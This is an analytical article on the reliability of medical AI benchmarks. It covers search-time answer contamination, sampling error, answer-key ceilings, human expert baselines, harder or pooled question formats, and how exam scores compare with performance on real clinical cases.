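
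### Answers found during the test

A search agent can find a benchmark's answers online even if its training data didn't contain them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of contamination: the search results link to the benchmark's own files or to an exam site, the agent opens a page that contains the question but not its answer, or it opens a page that contains both. They studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches they could all inspect, on six medical and scientific benchmarks.

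The agent found the question and its answer together for 507 of 2,089 MedMCQA questions (24%) but only 34 of 1,273 MedQA questions (3%). Based on the published figures, its accuracy on MedMCQA was about 95% where it had found the answer and 85% on the rest. The inflation formula then gives 0.24 × 10, or about 2.4 points. Web access raised the agent's score by 14.9 points, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate reading rather than from finding the answers.

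Wang and colleagues estimate the score inflation at up to 4 points on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems too high as an estimate of copying, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of those questions, which could add at most 2 points.

Commercial agents are harder to inspect because they show only their final answer and a list of sources. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak can't have helped it much. On a harder benchmark, opening such pages could raise the score far more.

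Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA its leakage rate was 78%, because the questions come from papers in PubMed. Finding the paper defeats PubMedQA's original purpose, because the paper states the conclusion that the model is supposed to draw, but in a retrieval task the model is supposed to find the paper.

### What the remedies cost

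The easiest precaution is a marker string, a long random code that the builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on one of them. This precaution depends on developers' cooperation, and the marker is lost when someone copies a question without it, such as a student making a flashcard.

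Blocking websites takes little extra work. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that agents reached labelled test sets on the dataset site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy on those questions fell when they blocked the site. But blocking one site still leaves forums and exam-preparation pages available, and limiting a search by date is also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web. A frozen collection takes work to build, but it gives every agent the same pages. If the agent has to search the live web, the tester should log every query and page so that an auditor can remove affected questions and recalculate the score.

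A private test set costs more, because someone has to run the models and keep the answers secret. Outsiders also can't find errors in the answer key unless the owner lets a few auditors see it. Testing a company's model reveals the questions to the company, so the tester needs an agreement that the company won't train on them. A private set also helps only if researchers use it. MedMCQA has unpublished test answers and scores submissions through a leaderboard, but Nananukul and Kejriwal used its public validation questions to match an earlier study.

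Fresh questions give the clearest evidence but cost the most. Humanity's Last Exam offered $200 in prizes per published question. At that rate, 300 new questions would cost $60,000 before any review, and the builder would have to pay again for the next round. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing new questions on a dated schedule and reporting a separate score for those that appeared after a model's training data ended. A hospital with a smaller budget could have its own clinicians write 100 questions and keep them off the web. That would be enough to detect a large drop in score, but not a 2-point drop.

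## Reading a score: sampling error, ceilings and comparison with experts

The number of questions in a benchmark limits how small a difference it can detect. Results tables often give scores to a tenth of a point, but on most medical benchmarks even a one-point gap between two models means very little.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its builder could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is:

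√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. In the test of fourteen models by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the top scores were 94.7% on MedQA's 1,273 questions and 81.6% on PubMedQA's 500:

- MedQA: 1.96 × √(0.947 × 0.053 ÷ 1,273) = 0.012, or ±1.2 points
- PubMedQA: 1.96 × √(0.816 × 0.184 ÷ 500) = 0.034, or ±3.4 points

Many published tests are far smaller. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies of biomedical exam questions and found that the median number of questions tested was 31. A model that gets 28 of 31 right scores 90%, but the formula above gives a range of 80% to 101%, and no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson method gives 75% to 97%. Small samples probably explain part of the spread in published results, such as GPT-4's scores in gross anatomy, which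 range from 62% to 100%.

The margin of error covers only chance in the choice of questions. Wrong answer keys, a different prompt or a lower reasoning setting can shift a score by more than that margin, and adding questions doesn't reduce any of these effects.

### Four models near the top

The table shows the four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, with the 95% margin for the top score in each column.

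| Model | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) | MedBullets (%) | All 3,076 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 89.1 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 86.8 |
| Margin (points) | ±1.2 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 | ±3.5 | ±1.1 |

On MedQA, the best of these models answered nine more questions correctly than the worst. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat all four as tied because the models' ranges overlap on every benchmark. This rule is cautious because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is too large to attribute to chance.

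A paired comparison makes better use of the data. The models answered the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower all their scores together and tells us little about which is better. The useful questions are those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If *b* questions went only to the first model and *c* only to the second, the difference in their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately:

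√(*b* + *c*)/*n*

Over all 3,076 questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 2,717 right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 2,671, a difference of 46 questions or 1.5 points. If the two models had taken separate tests of this size, the margin on the difference would be ±1.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But the four leading models disagreed with one another on only 445 questions, so there are at most 445 that only one of these two got right. The paired margin is therefore at most 1.96 × √445 ÷ 3,076, or ±1.3 points, which is smaller than the lead.

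This is still not enough to rank the four models. Four models make six pairs, so there is a fair chance that one difference looks statistically significant by luck. Of the 46 questions, 28 come from PubMedQA, whose answer key is open to dispute. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna are only 14 questions apart, and each leads on one benchmark. A hospital choosing among these four would do better to decide on price, privacy or a test on its own cases.

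Choosing the best scorer after seeing the results adds another error, because the highest of many scores is usually slightly inflated by luck. Nananukul and Kejriwal also let groups of models vote on each answer. The best group of four scored 89.4%, about a point above the best single model, but they chose it from 495 possible groups after seeing the results. They describe the figure as a limit on what voting could achieve. A leaderboard with hundreds of entries has the same problem, and retesting the top few on fresh questions would reduce it.

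### What is left to measure

A saturated benchmark has few questions left that some models get right and others get wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted the questions that all twelve of their main models answered correctly and those that all twelve missed.

| Benchmark | Questions | All twelve right | All twelve wrong | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 668 | 12 | 593 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 395 | 48 | 557 |
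| PubMedQA | 500 | 286 | 42 | 172 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 99 | 5 | 199 |
| Total | 3,076 | 1,448 (47.1%) | 107 (3.5%) | 1,521 (49.4%) |

Only the remaining half of the questions affects the ranking. That share still overstates how useful the questions are for comparing strong models, because some of the twelve models are weak, and only 445 questions divide the top four. Saturation therefore depends on which models are compared. MedQA barely separates the leaders, but it still separates the small models that a hospital could run itself.

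Errors in the answer key set a ceiling below 100%. A model that always gave the medically correct answer would score 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of questions with a wrong key. In the Google audit of MedQA described earlier, 2.9% of questions probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one right answer. If the model was marked wrong on half of the questions with more than one right answer, it would score about 96.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol's reported 96.86% is already at that level, which doesn't account for the 3.8% of questions that lack necessary information.

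The audit's figures depend on how many physicians had to agree, so the ceiling could be a few points lower. A model can also score above the ceiling by matching wrong answers in the key, perhaps because it has memorised the key or learned an outdated rule from the same textbooks as the examiner. Gains above about 97% on MedQA are therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at medicine.

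### Why PubMedQA scores have stopped rising

The best PubMedQA score in 2026, 81.6%, is only two questions better than the 81.2% that Nananukul and Kejriwal list for GPT-4 in 2023. They took the older figure from *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, where the main table lists GPT-4 at 81.2% and Med-PaLM 2 at 77.4%, but the appendix lists GPT-4 at 77.4% and Med-PaLM 2 at 81.8%. In both tables, the best 2023 score is between 81% and 82%, so there has been no measurable progress since.

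The difficulty of judging a study from its abstract probably doesn't explain why models have not improved at it, because stronger models should still do better than weak ones, and they hardly do. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.8%, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's 78.0%, although the two are 27 points apart on MedQA. A vote of all twelve models reached only 82.2%, so the models share most of their errors.

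The labels from Jin and colleagues suggest a different explanation. On the test set, the annotator who had read the papers' conclusions originally chose the same label as the final key 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the annotator who had not read them. An annotator's label could differ from the key only if the two had first disagreed, so they disagreed on between 22% and 32% of the test questions. For those questions, the key records the outcome of their discussion.

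The annotators also reserved "maybe" for answers that held under some conditions or for some treatments but not others. They answered "yes" if the paper's results pointed that way, however small the study. Without this rule, a model has no clear basis for choosing between "yes" and "maybe". For example, all twelve models answered "yes" when asked whether counting follicles in the ovary predicts the outcome of IVF better than a woman's age and hormone level, but the answer key is "maybe".

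Disputed labels probably account for most of the plateau, though models could also share a real weakness, such as giving too much weight to a single significant result. A tester could add the annotators' rule to the prompt and see whether scores rise. If scores don't rise, several physicians could independently label the 214 questions that at least one model missed. A missed question should count as a model error if the physicians agree with the key, but not if they disagree with one another.

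### What a human baseline must state

To judge from a results table whether a model has overtaken doctors, the reader needs to know who the "human experts" were, how many answered each question, and whether they answered the same questions as the model in the same form. Their tools, time and pay also matter. For instance, ChemBench's chemists saw drawings of molecules where models saw text, and the researchers who answered LitQA2 had a financial reason to guess.

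The 87% expert score quoted for MedQA fails most of these tests. It probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU. The paper states, without giving a source, that candidates at the 95th percentile of the US licensing exams get around 87% right. That figure describes a very good exam candidate, who may not yet be a doctor, on an exam that isn't MedQA.

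MedMCQA's expert score of 90% has a similar origin. Pal and colleagues say it is the average mark of "merit candidates" in the real entrance exams. But Warner and colleagues note that MedMCQA also includes questions from mock tests, and nobody reports testing these candidates on the benchmark itself. The best models' score of 83.8% is therefore only weak evidence that they remain below experts. For the same reason, the 94.7% on MedQA doesn't firmly establish that models have surpassed experts.

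PubMedQA's human score of 78% does at least come from the same questions that the models answer. It is the score of one medical-degree candidate, the annotator who labelled the questions without reading the abstracts' conclusions. This person also helped to settle the answer key. Against the other annotator's original labels, the same answers would have scored between 68% and 78%. Jin and colleagues regard 78% as a lower bound, because a group of people usually does better than one person. With only one person tested, a sampling formula can't show how much another doctor's score would differ.

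| Baseline | Who | How many | Same questions as the models? | Tools, time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 87% | Top US exam candidates | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| MedMCQA, 90% | Merit candidates in Indian exams | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| PubMedQA, 78% | Medical-degree candidate | 1 | Yes | Abstract without its conclusion; time and pay not stated |

Nananukul and Kejriwal average these three figures, weighted by question count, to get a human-expert baseline of 86.5%, and report that most small models fall 8 to 21 points below it. The differences between the models are real, but no person or group scored 86.5% on these questions.

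The same checks apply in biology. In 2025, a researcher tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that the best ones beat the published expert scores on several, without using tools. These included the biology questions in GPQA, the cloning problems in LAB-Bench, and the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virologists. To put the benchmarks on one scale, the study used this formula:

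(model's score − experts' score) ÷ (1 − experts' score)

Zero means equal to the experts and 1 means a perfect score. The result depends heavily on which expert score is used. GPQA's specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised later. A model that scored 70% would get +0.14 with the lower figure and −0.15 with the higher one. The formula also treats 100% as attainable, which errors in the answer key may prevent.

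A twofold lead over experts, like the one in virology, is much harder to dismiss than a lead of a few points. But the expert scores came from separate projects with different people and conditions, so the study's results don't establish that models are further ahead of experts in one subject than in another.

### A perfect score on the licensing exam

In the summer of 2025, OpenEvidence announced that its medical tool was the first AI to score 100% on the US licensing exam (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). Someone deciding whether to buy the tool first needs to know how many questions it answered. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, and a perfect score on 100 questions with a rate of up to 3%.

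Errors in the answer key also make a perfect score less likely. If 2.9% of the keys were wrong, as in the strict audit of MedQA, a model that always gave the right answer would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of scoring 100% on 300 questions. Official exam questions may well have fewer wrong keys than MedQA, which includes mock questions. If they don't, a score of 100% suggests that someone removed the disputed questions or that the model had learned the key. The buyer should also ask whether the tool could search the web, whether questions with images counted, and whether this was the only attempt.

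When a paper in *Nature Medicine* later found that general models beat specialised tools on popular medical benchmarks, OpenEvidence objected that the general models had already seen the questions and answers. The same objection would apply to OpenEvidence's own exam result if the company used published questions. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. Even if the claim is accurate, it gives a buyer little reason to prefer this tool, because several general models already score above 94% on similar questions.

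### Harder questions

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder exam. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* from 37,543 questions, including many from licensing exams and 17 US specialty board exams. They removed questions that any of their weaker test models answered correctly in all four attempts, and those that people had found easy. Language models then reworded the rest and added wrong answers to give each text question ten options, and licensed physicians reviewed the results. About 2,450 text questions remained, fewer than a tenth of those they started with.

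Scores fell sharply, with GPT-4o answering 30.4% of the text questions correctly and o1 44.7%, compared with 42.6% for medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. But to save money, Zuo and colleagues ran o1 on only a tenth of the questions, so its 2.1-point lead over the students and trainees is well within its margin of error of about ±6 points. These scores are also from early 2025, so they don't indicate how much room for improvement the exam leaves for the models of late 2026.

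One strength of the human baseline is that hundreds of people had answered most of the questions. However, Zuo and colleagues used those same answers to select hard questions, so the human score on the selected questions is low by design. People also answered the original versions, before extra wrong options were added. Zuo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the clinical content is the same, but a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. If the originals had five options and people guessed blindly when they didn't know the answer, the correction for guessing implies that the human score would drop from 42.6% to about 35% with ten options.

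Selecting for difficulty can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam probably did. If 18% of its biology and chemistry answers are wrong, as its organisers estimate, an ideal model would score about 82%. The ceiling would be 71% if FutureHouse's estimate of 29% is right. A model that scored 90% on the original questions would be giving many wrong answers that match the key.

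### Pooling the answers

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make existing questions harder without writing new ones. They take several questions on the same topic or passage, put all the options in one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer, using each option at most once.

The invented cough question could share a pool of answer options with questions about a woman with pneumonia, a smoker coughing up blood and a child with asthma. The antibiotic, the CT scan and the inhaled steroid would then be plausible answers for the other patients, and the man's question would have about a dozen other options. A model that can identify the answer directly should still choose it, but one that relied on ruling out three weak distractors may not.

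For *N* questions and a pool of *M* options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is:

(*M* − *N*)!/*M*!

If five questions with four options each share a single pool of options, and each option can be used only once, the chance of guessing all five answers correctly is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate questions. The method fails if an option from one question also correctly answers another, as "stop lisinopril" would for the man with the cough. Eltahir and colleagues had three models check for such overlaps and flagged a question when two of the models found one.

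All eighteen models did worse with pooled options. On GPQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% and GPT-OSS 120B from 65.5% to 50.8%. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting where possible, so the scores are lower than they would normally be. The longer prompt does not seem to explain the drops. On a reading test, the researchers kept the pool the same size but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, and every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

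Pooling helps less with the strongest models, for which saturation is the main problem. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%. Eltahir and colleagues also report how often a model answers every question in a group correctly, and on GPQA the best result drops from 55% to 35%. This lower score mostly reflects the stricter scoring rather than much more room for improvement, since a model that gets each question right 81.2% of the time would get five independent questions right about 35% of the time (0.812⁵ = 0.353).

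The method is more useful for testing whether a model notices that the right answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues removed some correct answers from the pool and allowed the model to reply "none". Even the strongest model still gave an answer to 38% of the GPQA questions whose correct answer had been removed, and to 54% of those among MedXpertQA's image questions. A benchmark builder can run this test on an old exam with very little work, but pooling doesn't correct wrong answer keys or stop a model from recognising answers it has memorised.

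## Comparing exam scores with performance on clinical cases

A hospital that chooses a model by its exam score assumes that higher-scoring models also do better on patients' cases. Researchers can test this by giving several models both an exam and a set of clinical cases, without human help, and checking whether the two scores rise together. The result depends heavily on which models they compare and what the cases require.

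### How a strong correlation can mislead

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here are invented scores for eight models:

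| Model | Exam (%) | Clinical cases (%) | Exam rank | Case rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 71 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 95 | 66 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 94 | 73 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 93 | 68 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 68 | 47 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 55 | 38 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 41 | 25 | 8 | 8 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so the correlation for all eight models is 1 − 60/504, or 0.88. For the top four alone, the sum is still 10 but *n* is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 60/60, or zero. The exam scores are a good reason to reject model H, but they don't help in choosing between A and C. Most hospitals choose among models like the top four, whose exam scores are so close that sampling error could change their order.

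### Published clinical evaluations of 85 models

The largest comparison of this kind, Kim and Yoon's *Questioning Our Questions* (2025), draws on 168 studies that each tested at least three models, for a total of 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models. For each clinical task, Kim and Yoon compared the models' ranking with their ranking on a benchmark, and they gave more weight to tasks with more test cases.

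Of the 15 benchmarks examined, MedQA had the highest correlation with clinical performance, at 0.59. Its Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.52. If there were no ties, MedQA put about 76% of pairs in the same order as clinical performance did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Much of this predictive power seems to have little to do with medicine. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, the same as MedMCQA. HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52, higher than PubMedQA's 0.39. A model that is better at most things is usually better at clinical tasks too, and almost any reasonably hard test will detect that.

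MedQA predicted some clinical skills much better than others:

| Clinical skill | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management, including long-term care | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 | 13 |

Kim and Yoon conclude that MedQA misses communication with patients, long-term care and the extraction of information from records. The evidence is strongest for extraction, where the correlation is lowest. The correlation for answering patients comes from only seven tasks, and the average task included 3.6 models, so this correlation could easily change with more data.

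Of the evaluations that Kim and Yoon describe as measuring real-world clinical performance, 66% were multiple choice and 39% used board exams or quizzes. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with performance on tasks taken from board exams and 0.54 with performance on tasks based on clinical vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. The lower figure is more useful to a hospital, because the higher one mostly shows that one exam predicts another. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores from the models' other results, which may have obscured differences between the benchmarks.

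Language models can do better on recall than on clinical cases, even within one exam. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, which used an exam on prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on the matching questions. On questions that described a patient, the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. A chief physician is a demanding comparison, though, and the models matched or outperformed a mid-career doctor overall.

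### Matching exam questions to hospital records

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with the records of a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and found its code in a standard medical vocabulary. They then searched for ten clinical notes that listed it under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors record what they concluded and decided to do. For the invented question about the man with a dry cough, the search would return notes for ten patients whose plans mentioned losartan. The model had to reach the doctor's decision from the clinical note, without answer options.

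| Model | MedQA (%) | Hospital cases (%) | Hospital cases when the matching MedQA answer was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 |

Every model scored 6 to 43 points lower on the hospital cases than on MedQA. Llama 3 was second to last on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. The paper describes the relationship as a modest correlation, but the rank correlation for these seven models is −0.04, which is close to zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which partly explains its low score, but leaving GPT-4 out only raises the correlation to about 0.1.

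The last column is meant to show whether getting an exam question right predicts success with similar patients. Alaa and colleagues compare it with the overall score on hospital cases and find little improvement. Comparing it with the score on cases whose matching exam question the model got wrong is more informative. If all the figures cover the same questions, PMY MedLlama got about 9% of those cases right, compared with 45% when its exam answer was right. For GPT-4, the figures are about 26% and 29%. For some models, then, an exam answer did help predict success with similar patients, even though the total exam score was useless for ranking the models.

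The questions also match the patients only loosely, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors prescribe losartan for high blood pressure and for kidney disease in diabetes, and most of those patients have no cough. A model might also suggest a sensible alternative that the doctor did not choose. The scores on hospital cases therefore probably underestimate how often the models made an acceptable decision.

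MedQA also focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the hospital notes do. The notes mention far more medical concepts per patient, many of them irrelevant to the decision, whereas an exam writer includes only what the candidate needs.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The near-zero correlation in the hospital comparison is compatible with Kim and Yoon's 0.59. The comparison covers only seven models, too few to measure a correlation precisely, and its 95% range runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7.

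The studies also compared different models. Kim and Yoon tested models ranging from early ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and differences that large tend to show up on any test. The models in the hospital study were more similar to each other, and several were versions of Llama with extra medical training. Such training can raise an exam score without improving anything else, which would weaken the correlation further.

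Finally, the tasks differed. Most of Kim and Yoon's evaluations used tidy multiple-choice questions, while the hospital notes were long and cluttered, with no answer options. The skill in Kim and Yoon's analysis closest to reading these notes is extracting information from clinical text, and its correlation with MedQA was only 0.28.

The two studies support using an exam to rule out weak models, but they give a hospital little reason to prefer the higher-scoring of two strong models, especially for work with patient records. Both mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier, before most developers had released models trained to reason at length. Nobody has published a comparison on the same scale for the models of late 2026.

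### Cases revealed in stages

An exam question usually supplies all the relevant facts at once, but a doctor starts with a patient's complaint and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases that reveal information in stages. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At each stage they answered questions, first about possible diagnoses, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Each question had one or more correct answers.

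*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, says that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. It also says that all of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The paper says only that failure rates "often" exceeded 80%.

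A response counted as a failure unless it included every correct answer and no wrong ones. Suppose the expected list for the man with the cough is a drug side effect, asthma and acid reflux. A model that lists the first two and adds postnasal drip fails, exactly like a model that lists three cancers. Long lists make a perfect answer unlikely even for a good model. If a question has ten options and the model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is:

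0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

Under strict scoring, a model that judges 85% of the options correctly can still have a failure rate of 80%. A final-diagnosis question usually has a single answer, so strict scoring affects it much less. The number of answers required therefore explains part of the contrast between the two stages.

Scoring doesn't explain the whole gap between final and differential diagnosis, because differential diagnosis was also the weakest stage when the models received partial credit. In Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The weakness is real, but much smaller than comparing "over 90% right" with "over 80% wrong" suggests.

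Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as models settling on one answer too early. The failure rate isn't enough to establish this, because a model that names one condition and stops gets the same rate as one that leaves a single condition off a long list. Counting missed diagnoses and wrong additions separately would distinguish these models. Missing a dangerous condition is far worse for patients than adding an unlikely one, so a builder should also report the share of dangerous conditions missed.

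The researchers left reasoning off where they could and disabled web search, so the results probably understate what the models can do. No doctors answered the questions for comparison, and the models' results would look quite different if doctors also gave a fully correct list only 30% of the time.

The study also introduced a combined score, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to penalise uneven performance. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a chart with five axes and measures the area of the resulting shape. With accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the chart, the score is:

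(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5

Rao and colleagues point out that this score separates the models better than accuracy does, with a range of 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra separation arises because the formula multiplies accuracies together, so a model with 80% in every area scores 0.64 and one with 88% scores 0.77. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so a hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

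### Removing what the answer should depend on

Another way to investigate an exam score is to change the questions so that a model with the right skill should respond differently. *Nature Medicine* published a study of this kind in June 2026, *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. In the 2025 preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models on medical questions with images. Their affiliation makes the study harder to dismiss as an outsider's attack on AI.

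The first test removed the images from the questions. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Most of the JAMA questions evidently don't require reading the image, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can interpret scans.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from other questions, its score fell to exactly 20%. The original wrong options must have given clues, perhaps because question writers pick diagnoses that resemble the right one. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which the benchmark counts as wrong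 even though a doctor would want that response.

In another 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This suggests that the model relied partly on associations between the text and the original answer. But the researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read, and they don't report how clinicians scored on the altered questions.

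The preprint's claim that trivial changes flip answers has weaker support. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points (ten of 175 questions) without the images and raised it by 4.6 points with them, and both changes could be due to chance.

The models may have been out of date by the time the journal published the study, since the preprint's newest model, GPT-5, was about ten months old in June 2026. The exact figures may therefore not apply to current models. The findings about the questions are more likely to hold, because if GPT-5 can answer most of the JAMA set without images, a stronger model probably can too.

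Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) changed how cases were presented to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's index by 39%, the largest drop among the four. When the researchers added a contradiction to 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five where the other three models did not. All four were equally consistent in judging which problem was most urgent. Models differ in how much these changes affect them, so a hospital has to test the version it plans to use.

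### Models against physicians

The strongest results in the models' favour come from real emergency patients. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave two experienced physicians and OpenAI's o1 the text of patient records from 76 cases at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, graded them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

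| Point in the stay | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases, and the two physicians were right in 42 and 38. The blinding worked, since the graders nearly always answered "can't tell" when asked whether a list came from a person or a model. The records were unedited and came from ordinary patients, so the result also weakens any claim that language models in general can't handle cluttered notes. GPT-4's 28% in the hospital study by Alaa and colleagues is weak evidence of what later models can do.

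Rao and colleagues also tested o1 and found that all their models were weak at differential diagnosis. Differences in grading explain much of the disagreement. In the emergency study, a list of diagnoses passed if it included the right one, while in the staged cases it failed if anything was missing or wrong. Neither rule is quite what a clinician needs, because the lenient one doesn't penalize unnecessary suggestions, which can lead to unnecessary tests, and the strict one penalizes a trivial omission as much as a fatal one.

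The physicians in the emergency study worked only from text and could not see or question the patient. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors often decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which the study did not test. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The title of the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, went further than this evidence supports. The published title omits "Superhuman".

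Microsoft reported a much larger lead in October 2026, also in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. According to 字母榜's Chinese-language report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), it correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult NEJM cases, compared with about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up. In one case, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disorder. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

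*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the comparison group consisted of generalists, who in practice would call a specialist for such a patient. The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual, so the 83% does not measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cold. A hospital would have to test that on consecutive patients, most of them with common problems.

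In a Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, five models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got better ratings than clinicians on most measures of quality, with the largest differences in safety and accuracy of reasoning. The models' answers were also much longer, which could explain some of their advantage in completeness but is a less convincing explanation for their greater accuracy.

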